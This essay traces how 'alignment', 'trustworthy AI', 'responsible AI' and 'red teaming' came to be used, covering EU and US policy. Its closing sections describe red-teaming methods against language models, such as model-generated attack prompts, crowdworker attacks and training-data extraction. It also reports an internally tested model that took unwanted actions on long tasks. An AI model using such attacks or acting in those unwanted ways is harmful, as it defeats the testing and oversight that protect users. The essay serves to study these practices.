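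### Whose wishes count

These definitions would have a system serve different people.

| Source | What an aligned system does or is | Whose wishes it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2014 | "provably aligned with human values" | Humanity's |
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | "reliably pursues beneficial goals" | Humanity's, once someone has specified them |
| Christiano, 2018 | Tries to do what its operator wants | The operator's |
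| *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, 2018 | Behaves "in accordance with the user's intentions" | The user's |
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | "helpful, honest, and harmless" | Left open: users, developers, humanity or others |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Acts "in accordance with user intentions" | The user's, as paid raters judge them |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Follows "human intent" | Unspecified humans' |

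Askell and colleagues pointed out that one AI is very unlikely to be fully aligned with two people at once, since any two people want at least some different things. For example, if one of them asks for help bombing the other, the assistant can't do what both want.

Ouyang and colleagues were unusually frank about whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. Their raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the raters' instructions. The prompts came from customers, most of whom had joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

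A customer may also want something different from what the people using its product want. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible. Quanta Magazine had already called YouTube's recommendation system misaligned for a similar reason. YouTube built it to maximize viewing time, and it reportedly did so by recommending increasingly extreme videos. This served the company's goal, so the system was misaligned only if alignment includes viewers' interests.

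### Was the word diluted?

Christiano has written that Yudkowsky and others object to how much "alignment" now covers. Their objection makes sense, because a chatbot's politeness is weak evidence of whether a far more capable system would resist correction. If "alignment" covers both making chatbots polite and keeping far more capable systems correctable, a company can solve the easier problem and report progress on the harder one.

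Christiano thought some of the critics were themselves responsible for this. Yudkowsky had defined alignment as the whole problem of developing advanced AI so that running it has good results in the real world. Christiano replied that almost everyone in AI believes their work helps with that, so the definition would include AI ethics and even research that makes models more capable. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to Soares and Fallenstein's definition, which is limited to systems smarter than humans.

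Researchers at the laboratories argued that work on current models was a step towards aligning superhuman systems. Ouyang and colleagues admitted that they were not directly addressing the difficulties that arise only with such systems. But they could see which techniques worked on current models, and several proposals for aligning superhuman systems used RLHF as a component. They also found that InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French or answer questions about code, though its training had included few examples of either. That is encouraging if people will never be able to supervise every task an AI performs.

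Askell and colleagues shared the concern that aligning extremely capable AI would be a different kind of problem, but they thought the best way to study it was to align current models first. They reasoned that if they and others kept failing, they would learn which parts were hardest and have a good argument for more caution in building larger models.

OpenAI's 2023 announcement that RLHF will not scale to superintelligence weakened one version of this reply. If OpenAI is right, success with a chatbot doesn't show that the original problem is nearly solved. Researchers can still learn from practicing on current systems, much as Russell suggested when he included unintelligent machines in the problem.

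The people who applied "alignment" to products came from within the field and had not simply borrowed the word for marketing. Christiano and Leike both helped write the InstructGPT paper. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", co-wrote Anthropic's paper on the helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Commercial pressure probably had more effect on which part of the problem got resources than on the choice of word, because customers will pay for a model that follows instructions, while a theory of how a future machine should reason about its own off switch has no obvious customer.

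### A system that does what its maker intended

Some safety engineers have a different objection, which applies to both current and future systems. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that AI researchers were confusing safety with meeting a requirement. In engineering, a system requirement states what a system must do to satisfy the people it is for. What those people intend and value is subjective, so value alignment is one type of system requirement. Safety means keeping the system from harming the world around it, so engineers have to look for harm from a system that works as specified as well as from one that breaks down. Khlaaf thought that developers who measured safety by whether a system was "meeting its intent" were neglecting this duty.

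Khlaaf illustrated the difference with two requirements for a self-driving car. The system requirement is to get into the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement forbids crossing a lane boundary if that would make another road user traveling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 meters per second squared.

Suppose the car is traveling at a steady 10 meters per second and has to move left for its turn. A motorcyclist in the left lane is 10 meters behind, traveling at a legal 15 meters per second. The car changes lanes. The motorcyclist takes one second to react, which leaves a gap of 5 meters in which to slow by 5 meters per second. The braking required is the square of the difference in speed divided by twice the remaining distance, or 5² ÷ (2 × 5) = 2.5 meters per second squared. The road is wet, and the motorcyclist skids and breaks a wrist.

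The car did what its maker built it to do, and its passenger made the turn. To meet the safety requirement, the car needed a gap of at least 11.25 meters, which includes 5 meters for the motorcyclist's reaction and 6.25 meters for braking at the permitted rate. To find that figure, the maker would have had to ask who else would be on the road and what the car might do to them, rather than what passengers wanted.

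An alignment researcher could reply that the maker also wanted motorcyclists to stay unhurt, so the car failed to do what its maker intended. Ouyang and colleagues do count avoiding harm among a user's implicit intentions. Khlaaf answers that good intentions don't replace a risk assessment, because complex systems can meet a well-meant specification and still cause harm nobody has thought about. The maker of this car may have cared a great deal about motorcyclists without ever working out the gap.

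Khlaaf's argument is strongest against definitions that refer only to the intentions of a user or operator. "Harmless" covers other people too, and Askell and colleagues accepted that developers would need further protections for systems that were not fully aligned. Under Christiano's definition, an aligned assistant could still make a serious mistake, so alignment did not guarantee safety. Khlaaf probably goes too far in denying that alignment is part of safety. Khlaaf's own account of safety also covers harm from a system that fails to do what people intended, and a machine that pursues the wrong goal fails in that way.

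Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "AI safety" for almost the opposite reason. He argued that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because staying up is part of being a bridge, and that anyone building an advanced AI should likewise treat its good behavior as part of the job. But a bridge that stays up can still push floodwater into a village upstream, and Khlaaf's method is meant to find that sort of harm.

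### How OpenAI uses the word now

OpenAI has recently used "alignment" for both current models and superintelligence. In a livestream on October 28, 2025, the company divided safety into five layers: value alignment, goal alignment, reliability, adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack) and systemic safety. Value alignment concerns what an AI fundamentally cares about and whether it can keep to higher-level principles. OpenAI called this the most important long-term safety question for superintelligence, a use close to the word's meaning in 2014. OpenAI also treated alignment as only one part of safety, which avoids the simplest form of the confusion that Khlaaf described.

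OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in one sudden leap but no longer did. That change strengthens the case for practicing on current models. If capabilities grow in small steps, work on each model is reasonable preparation for the next, but a sudden leap could make earlier lessons useless.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an alignment problem with a model that the company was testing internally. According to OpenAI, the model could work on its own for long periods, and its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company suspended access. Before restoring limited access, it wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, added monitoring that follows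 a whole sequence of actions, and let users see and control more of what the model did. Soares and Fallenstein had warned about systems that pass their tests and then behave unexpectedly in use. They expected a theory to prevent this, while OpenAI relied on watching the model and being able to stop it.

A separate OpenAI framework covers how the company investigates and discloses misalignment in its models. OpenAI's index of publications, *Research and releases*, lists the framework with six initial reports. The index also describes the safety overview for the model GPT-6 Astra, which covers "stronger alignment and misuse safeguards". In 2022, OpenAI postponed training InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests. The Astra overview treats stopping malicious users as its own task, alongside alignment.

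## Why the European Union chose "trustworthy AI" and who objected

In 2018, when "alignment" was still used mostly by researchers, the European Commission wanted a term for everything it hoped to get from AI. Its advisers chose "trustworthy AI" and set out seven requirements for it. Safety was part of one, and the others included privacy, fairness and human oversight.

The Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 aimed to increase investment, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure an adequate ethical and legal framework. In June the Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) to write ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations. The group explained its choice of "trustworthy" in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). It thought people might hold back from using AI that wasn't demonstrably worthy of trust, and Europe would then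 miss AI's economic and social benefits. Calling AI "trustworthy" therefore implied protection for citizens and customers for companies. The group also wanted to "use ethics as inspiration to develop a unique brand of AI".

### The 52 experts and their guidelines

In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the expert group's 52 members, from firms such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. With lobbying associations included, industry held 26 seats, or half. Four members were experts in ethics, and ten organisations worked on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, said industry dominated the group too much. The software company SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to a lobbying association with its own seat. The group's chairman also sat on SAP's supervisory board. No member was an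 academic expert on data protection.

In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019) defends the process, which she coordinated for the Commission. Companies were included because they would be the ones applying the guidelines, which were voluntary. The group worked by consensus, so no faction could impose its views, and the rules allowed a vote only if consensus failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent, but nobody did. Consensus protects members from having a text forced on them, but it does less for those who want to keep a prohibition in, because their opponents can hold out for softer wording.

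The group published its draft on December 18, 2018, and received more than 500 comments. The campaign organization AlgorithmWatch and a team of Swiss researchers objected that "trustworthy AI" was not an appropriate framework. Others complained that the draft mixed up law and ethics, which could make legal duties look optional and encourage ethics washing. A small legal task force reviewed the text, and the group separated law from ethics. Under the final version, dated April 8, 2019 on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its social environment.

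The group also listed seven requirements:

- human oversight, and respect for people's ability to decide for themselves
- technical robustness, which includes safety
- privacy and sound handling of data
- transparency, so that people can trace and explain what a system does
- fairness, which includes avoiding unfair bias and making systems accessible
- attention to effects on society, democracy and the environment
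- accountability, which includes audits and redress

The group published a list of questions that developers could use to check each requirement. It had wanted to test the questions on real systems first, but its nine-month deadline left no time. In the draft, safety was a separate requirement, one of ten. The final version grouped it with resistance to attack, accuracy, reliability and a fallback plan. This grouping is fairly close to the engineering sense of "safety", while discrimination and privacy have their own headings.

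### The missing red lines

The group had asked two members to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. They were Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. The two held several workshops and proposed limits on autonomous weapons research, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and covert AI systems.

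Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed from the whole document. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, as one of those responsible. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final guidelines.

The wording had softened before the public saw it. The December draft discussed the same four subjects under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", with a note that the members had not agreed on how serious the concerns were. For example, the AI HLEG asked that scoring people in a limited area of life follow a transparent procedure and "ideally" include a way to opt out.

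This account comes from members who were unhappy with the result, so it may be unfair to the people they blamed. It is still plausible, because the companies had an obvious interest in the outcome and half the seats. Bergmann's part in it suggests that people from companies did not all think alike.

Metzinger also said, not quite accurately, that the document no longer had any non-negotiable principles. According to Smuha, the final text treats some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. If developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form". But developers make that judgment about their own systems. A company selling software that scores citizens could accept that dignity is absolute and still conclude that its product respects it, whereas a ban on citizen scoring would have prohibited the product whatever the company concluded.

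### Who removed the long-term risks

The draft also had a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns". It covered AI that might be conscious and could suffer, AI that makes moral judgments and acts on them, and AI that builds ever more powerful successors without supervision. The members wrote that the last kind "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had built those values in carefully. They thought such scenarios might be very unlikely but could cause very great harm, and wanted research to reduce the uncertainty.

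Long-term concerns about AI divided the group more than any other issue. According to Smuha, the members argued about artificial general intelligence and artificial moral agents until the last hour of their last meeting. The final guidelines kept only a brief passage on long-term concerns, which recommended assessing them regularly. A footnote added that some people counted general or conscious AI among these concerns, while many others thought that unrealistic.

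The evidence points to academics rather than industry as the source of this cut. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Smuha says that on the most disputed points, including this one, members often did not split according to the interests they represented. The group also included people worried about extinction, such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, a research centre on existential risk in Cambridge. Häggström (2019), who commented on the draft and worked with Metzinger on some passages for the guidelines, says their efforts did not make it into the final version.

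### Did industry invent the label?

As soon as the guidelines came out, Metzinger publicly called trustworthy AI "a marketing narrative invented by industry" (quoted in Freiman, 2022, *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*). He argued that the narrative was about developing future markets, and that the ethics debate was decoration for an investment strategy.

Freiman could not find who coined the term, but links its initial popularity to the expert group's draft. Companies had used similar language earlier. In a January 2002 memo, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff that "Trustworthy Computing", meaning software as dependable and secure as the electricity supply, was now their highest priority. In 2018, IBM researchers proposed that suppliers publish factsheets to increase trust in their AI services. But the US Department of Defense had already issued criteria for "trusted"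 computer systems in 1983. There is no good evidence that industry invented the label, though companies had helped make this kind of language familiar.

The stronger part of the objection is that "trustworthy AI" was marketing. The expert group itself wrote of a "brand", and its draft repeatedly used the phrase "Trustworthy AI made in Europe". The Commission was also promoting European AI in competition with American and Chinese products. The group's members later dropped "made in Europe" because they wanted the guidelines to cover all AI used in Europe, wherever it came from.

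Metzinger also argued that companies use ethics debates to delay laws. The evidence for this is mixed. The group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late, which gave companies a few more months without rules. In June 2019, though, the same group recommended that the Commission explore binding regulation of the "critical concerns" and consider compulsory audits and advance checks for systems that significantly affect people's lives. Members who only wanted to prevent regulation are unlikely to have agreed to these recommendations.

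Metzinger's verdict on the guidelines was less hostile than his best-known phrases. In the excerpts from his article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls them lukewarm and deliberately vague, but also the best in the world on the subject. A year later, in response to a Commission policy paper of February 2020 written without the group's direct input, he and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They still called the continued emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable" in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*.

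### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Metzinger also objected that "trustworthy AI" is "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argued that good, robust AI would help an untrustworthy company behave badly more effectively.

The objection depends on a distinction between trust and reliance. Someone whose ladder breaks was relying on a bad ladder, but someone whose colleague promised to hold the ladder and deliberately let go has been betrayed. Many philosophers therefore think that trust involves the other party's goodwill or moral obligations. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the resulting argument that AI systems cannot be trustworthy because they lack the motives or obligations that trustworthiness requires. By the same argument, they cannot be *un*trustworthy either, because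 the concept does not apply to them.

Freiman thinks the wording matters because people who see the machine as the thing to trust may also hold it responsible, and the companies that designed, sold and audited it may then escape scrutiny. He cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who wants companies to be accountable for all the software they build, just as a carmaker is when its self-driving car crashes. Another critic, Mark Ryan, would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

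The expert group heard the same objection in the consultation and partly answered it by adding a paragraph stating that trustworthiness concerns everyone involved in a system throughout its life, as well as the software. By that definition, a system in the hands of Metzinger's untrustworthy company is not trustworthy AI. The answer works less well if "trustworthy" becomes a product label, because a police force can misuse a system that has passed its assessment.

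Others defend applying the word to machines. Braun, Bleher and Hummel, in a paper Freiman describes, point out that people speak of trusting a prosthesis, a guide dog or an institution. Zanotti and colleagues start instead from the term's purpose. In their example, software that detects skin cancer may do as well as doctors in tests but worse on dark skin, if its training data included too few patients with dark skin. It may also be so opaque that nobody can reconstruct how it reached a diagnosis or say who should answer for a wrong one. Poor results for some patients are arguably a failure of reliability, but unclear responsibility is a different problem, and Zanotti and colleagues want a word that covers both.

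One proposal is to treat trust in people and trust in AI as two related notions. Both require reliability and something more, and both matter when someone is vulnerable. The extra element may be a moral obligation when the trusted party is a colleague, while for software it includes fairness, transparency and respect for the user's autonomy.

This is a good argument for having a concept wider than reliability, but a weaker one for calling that concept "trustworthy". Zanotti and colleagues accept that one could use a completely different notion for AI. Specialists can give a word a special meaning, but a patient who hears that the hospital's software is trustworthy will probably take the word in its ordinary sense. Freiman doubts that "reliable AI" will catch on, because too many policymakers already use "trustworthy AI".

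### From guidelines to rules

The expert group's term was better defined than rivals such as "ethical AI" or "AI for good". A developer could look up its three components and seven requirements and work through the questions. In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis objects that the EU's rules never define trust. He also finds the reasoning slightly circular, since AI seems to count as trustworthy because the EU regulates it. The group described in some detail what it wanted from AI systems, but did not explain why a system that met its requirements would deserve trust.

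The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, then used "trustworthy AI" in its principles of May 2019, and the G20 followed in June, but neither adopted the European list that defined it. Christiaens's *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* describes the European guidelines as an attempt to find common ground between the AI industry, ethicists and regulators. Governments seem to have found the phrase useful for the same reason.

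In December 2020 President Trump signed an order on "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government". It set nine principles for agencies, including accuracy, security, traceability and monitoring, and required them to list their uses of AI. It included civil rights and privacy in the principle that agencies must obey the law. The order did not cover defence or national security.

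The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave the word more content in January 2023, in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. A trustworthy system, in NIST's account, is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST also used the engineers' meaning of safety. Its definition, taken from an international standard, is that a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Like the EU, NIST listed bias and privacy separately, so it did not have to broaden "safety" to include them.

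The EU's AI Act of 2024 made parts of the scheme compulsory. Its stated purpose includes promoting "human centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", as quoted by Bareis. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as human oversight, accuracy and protection against attack, closely follow the expert group's requirements. Its outright prohibitions, which applied from February 2025, brought back some of the red lines.

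| Proposed red line | Expert group's draft, 2018 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Transparency and, ideally, an opt-out | Bans scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Automated identification | "Strong concerns" where law or core values do not clearly justify it | Bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions |
| AI in disguise | People should know, or be able to check, that they are dealing with AI | Requires disclosure |
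| Autonomous weapons | Supports Parliament's call for a common binding position | Does not cover military systems |

The legislators also went beyond the original list, for example by banning most systems that infer people's emotions at work or school. Even if the companies in the expert group won the 2019 argument over wording, their success on citizen scoring lasted about five years.

Long-term risks also returned under another name when legislators, after ChatGPT's release, added rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act's preamble lists loss of control, weapons and models that copy themselves among the dangers to consider. These are similar to the risks that the expert group had cut to a few lines and a footnote.

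"Trustworthy" is still in official use. European standards bodies have been working on an "AI trustworthiness framework" to help companies comply with the Act. An international standards report had already defined trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that others can verify. Khlaaf's objection to "alignment" also applies to this definition, since a system can meet the expectations of everyone consulted and still injure people nobody considered.

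In the United States, the definition of "trustworthy" has come under more pressure than the word itself. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its framework. An administration can therefore keep promoting trustworthy AI while changing which harms make a system untrustworthy. Long lists of concerns keep discrimination and privacy from being neglected, but they also make it easy to remove individual items.

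### "Responsible AI"

Companies often prefer "responsible AI", and several used "responsible" in the names of their teams and, later, of their policies for building more powerful models. The term also has academic roots in the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, which the University of Montreal sponsored in 2017 and the expert group drew on. "Responsible" usually describes the people who make or use a system, so it avoids Metzinger's complaint about trustworthy machines.

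Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025) that the term "responsible AI" should replace "AI safety". He compares AI to a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. In his view, harm depends on the application, such as fake pornographic images of real people, misinformation or a bad medical diagnosis. He wants developers to avoid building harmful applications and people to discourage harmful uses of good ones.

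Ng concedes that some products are different. An unsafe airplane has a large chance of a mishap even with a skilled and attentive pilot, because the fault is in how it was built. For recent AI systems, the laptop is a worse comparison than the airplane. OpenAI's own staff were using the model that took unwanted actions during long tasks in 2026, and the company had to change both the model and how people used it. The skin cancer software can also fail a patient even when the doctor uses it exactly as intended.

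The choice of word also affects who has to act. If harm lies in applications, the businesses that build them and the people who use them must do most of the work, and the few companies that train the underlying models less. Ng openly wants faster development. He believes Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit slowed Europe down by wasting time on "science-fiction AI fears", and that talking about responsibility would direct attention to actual problems. He counts addictive applications among those problems, though the narrower definitions of AI safety leave them out. He does not include a model that escapes its developers' control, because he thinks the technology itself cannot be unsafe.

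## How "red teaming" moved from the military to chatbot testing

Companies that call a new AI product safe or responsible often add that red teams have tested it. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary. The US military and computer security specialists used the term for decades before AI companies adopted it. Each group changed who the adversary was, what the team attacked and what counted as success.

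### From war games to computer networks

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the team colors to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's forces and red for the enemy's. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the term "red team" to the 1960s, when the US military used it in exercises that modeled the Soviet Union's behavior. Americans playing the Soviets attacked American plans and defenses to expose weaknesses that the planners had missed.

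After the September 11 attacks and intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army taught a broader version of red teaming at Fort Leavenworth, where officers learned to question their own side's assumptions. An officer can do this without staging a mock attack, for example by asking what happens if the local population doesn't welcome the troops. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions a much older counterpart, the devil's advocate, who from the thirteenth century argued against the Catholic Church's candidates for sainthood.

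The National Security Agency brought red teams into computer security in the 1980s to test classified systems. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes NIST, the US standards agency, which defines a red team as "a group of people authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". Here the adversary is a thief or a spy, and the target includes people and buildings as well as software. A red team might send employees a fake email from the IT department or try to talk its way into a server room. It succeeds if it reaches what a real intruder would want, such as customer records. The defenders also find out whether they would have noticed a real attack.

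### The proposal for AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report about criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, recommended bringing red teaming into AI. It described the practice as deliberate attacks on an organization's "systems and practices", with limits to prevent lasting damage. It urged AI developers to use red teams extensively to find and fix security vulnerabilities and "safety issues", a term that could also cover harms that involve no break-in.

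Two years later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that AI developers run such exercises and share what they learned about running them. It added that a laboratory's safety claims could be more trustworthy if it was known to have a red team that demonstrably used effective methods. So red teams were already supposed to reassure outsiders as well as find faults. According to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), most AI red teams then worked inside large industry and government laboratories.

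In 2022, researchers at two AI companies published papers that applied the term to language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind replaced the human attacker with a language model, which wrote half a million questions. A chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%, as offensive.

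The DeepMind team then trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive answers more often. One version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A high success rate can therefore come largely from exploiting one weakness. In other tests, the chatbot revealed private training data, gave out real phone numbers and discussed some groups of people more offensively than others.

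For Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on the company's models. The researchers instructed them to "make the AI behave badly". At each turn, the worker chose the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers did not define "harmful", which they considered complex and subjective. They used the workers' choices to train a model that scored replies for harmlessness, then used the scores to make the assistant safer.

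Larger models were harder to attack if Anthropic had trained them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but size made little difference for the other models. The hardest models to attack generated 16 replies to each prompt and showed only the two that scored as least harmful. They tended to avoid harmful replies by being evasive.

| Setting | Adversary | What the team attacks | What counts as success |
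|---|---|---|---|
| US military, 1960s | The Soviet Union | American plans and defenses | Exposing a weakness |
| Computer security | Thieves and spies | An organization's software, staff and buildings | Getting what an intruder would want |
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018 | Malicious users of AI and attackers of AI systems | AI systems and the organizations around them | Finding vulnerabilities and safety issues to fix |
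| Perez and colleagues, 2022 | Another language model | A chatbot | A reply that a classifier flags as offensive |
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | Crowdworkers | An AI assistant | A high rating from the worker who made the attack |

Between 2018 and 2022, the target of red teaming narrowed from an organization to the text a model produces. Insults, prejudice and misinformation began to count as harms alongside break-ins. Although company researchers had borrowed the term, they did much to bring about both changes.

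### A hacking conference and a presidential order

In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON, one of the world's largest hacking conferences, tried to make leading language models produce harmful content. Majumdar and colleagues call it the largest AI red teaming exercise until then. The organizers lowered technical barriers so that novices, and even children, could take part.

Each volunteer could complete only one timed task. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds working under such limits, at DEF CON and in Anthropic's exercise, typically pursued harms that were easy to provoke, so harder ones may have gone untested. When they reviewed the DEF CON event, its organizers had not published specific examples of the harmful outputs. Gillespie and colleagues thought the event showed that organizers could gather a wider range of people than most company red teams include. But the volunteers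 needed the companies' permission to use the models, and any later improvements depended on the companies' goodwill.

In October 2023, President Joe Biden's executive order on AI defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". These included harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behavior, limitations, and risks from misuse. The order required federal agencies to develop guidelines for such tests. It also required developers of models that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health to give the government the results of all their red-team safety tests.

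By this definition, almost any organized search for faults is red teaming. The order says only that dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do the work, so an adversary is not required. Feffer and colleagues objected that the definition did not specify which risks to test for, who should take part or what should happen to the results. When NIST asked for comments, even companies with experience of red teaming wanted a clearer definition and concrete guidance.

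President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, and his administration set out its own approach in the AI Action Plan that July. Red teaming continued without the order. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) names the European Union's AI Act as a law that adopted the practice. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that leading AI companies use their own staff and outside specialists to attack a model before release, and that the companies then summarize the findings in a system card, a public document about the model and its tests.

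### Useful testing or security theater

Feffer and colleagues studied what people were doing when they called their work red teaming. They reviewed 104 research papers and examined six exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at DEF CON.

The six red-teaming exercises showed little consistency. Anthropic tested Claude 2 for risks to national security, a concern that companies later wrote into their scaling policies, while other teams looked for "harmful" behavior in general. Some teams of experts worked for six or seven months, but crowdworkers and volunteers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some early work that testers called red teaming was closer to open-ended exploration of what a model could do. Only three of the exercises led to the publication of specific harmful outputs, and none of the reports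 gave the full cost.

All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led a company to withhold its model. A company may reasonably release a model after fixing its faults, so this doesn't prove the tests were for show. But the companies often published too little about their fixes for outsiders to judge. Feffer and colleagues also pointed to a conflict of interest. Employees may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, and outside testers who would recommend it usually can't enforce it.

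They concluded that offering red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. They were criticizing the claims made for red teaming, and accepted that companies might be using it effectively in private. They also had good evidence of its value, since in all six cases red teams found harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Outside researchers have also prompted repairs. One group warned OpenAI that ChatGPT could reveal its training data, then published its findings 90 days later. Only after that did OpenAI make the data harder to extract.

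One criticism from Feffer and colleagues is less convincing. They sorted the papers by whether people disagree about the risk, as with hate speech, or agree that a model should never produce the material, as with private data or phishing emails. Of the 104 papers, 69 studied only contested risks and 19 studied only agreed ones. Feffer and colleagues thought researchers were putting too much effort into outputs that may be acceptable in some contexts. But context matters for phishing emails too, since security teams write fake ones to train staff. People may also disagree about hate speech because only some of them are its targets.

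Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, make a more basic objection, that no amount of testing can guarantee a model's safety. They compare testing a model to testing ordinary software. A program that makes 30 yes-or-no decisions in a row can run in 2³⁰ ways, more than a billion, and testers can try only a fraction of them. To estimate the whole program's reliability, testers have to assume something about how errors are spread over the paths they haven't tried. The same difficulty arises with a language model because it accepts almost any text as a prompt.

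Companies still need to make claims about safety. Spelda and Stritecky argue that repeated rounds of training, testing and public announcements made these claims acceptable, even though the methods could not guarantee safety. In their view, this changed the public image of AI safety and prepared the way for Biden's order, which they say accepted alignment training and red teaming as sufficient.

Their argument about the limits of testing is sound, but engineers also accept some risk, so a test can be useful without offering a guarantee. Their account of the order is more speculative. The order uses the companies' term, which shows that the term spread but not why officials chose it. Requiring a test also doesn't imply that passing it is enough. Still, the 2020 recommendation said red teams could make a laboratory more trustworthy, which supports their view that reassurance was part of the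 purpose.

### What counts as a successful attack

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a classifier, another language model or a program that searches for refusal phrases. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging software.

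To see how much this matters, Wan and colleagues had eight automated judges assess the same 1,040 replies from two of Meta's models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The judges agreed on 928 replies, nearly all of them failed attacks, and split on the other 112. By one researcher's labels, the attacks succeeded against Llama-2 4.2% of the time and against Llama-3 5.0% of the time, so the models were about equally vulnerable. One automated judge put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, making Llama-3 look safer, while OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, making Llama-3 look more dangerous. After the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons, the gap favoring Llama-3 could be due to chance, but the gap favoring Llama-2 probably wasn't.

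Some of the disagreement came from errors. OpenAI's tool flagged replies that refused to help with a bomb, because they mentioned bombs. Other disagreements seemed to come from different definitions of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged the story for violence, and two others treated it as a parody. A company that reports only a success rate has still chosen how to count such cases, perhaps without realizing it.

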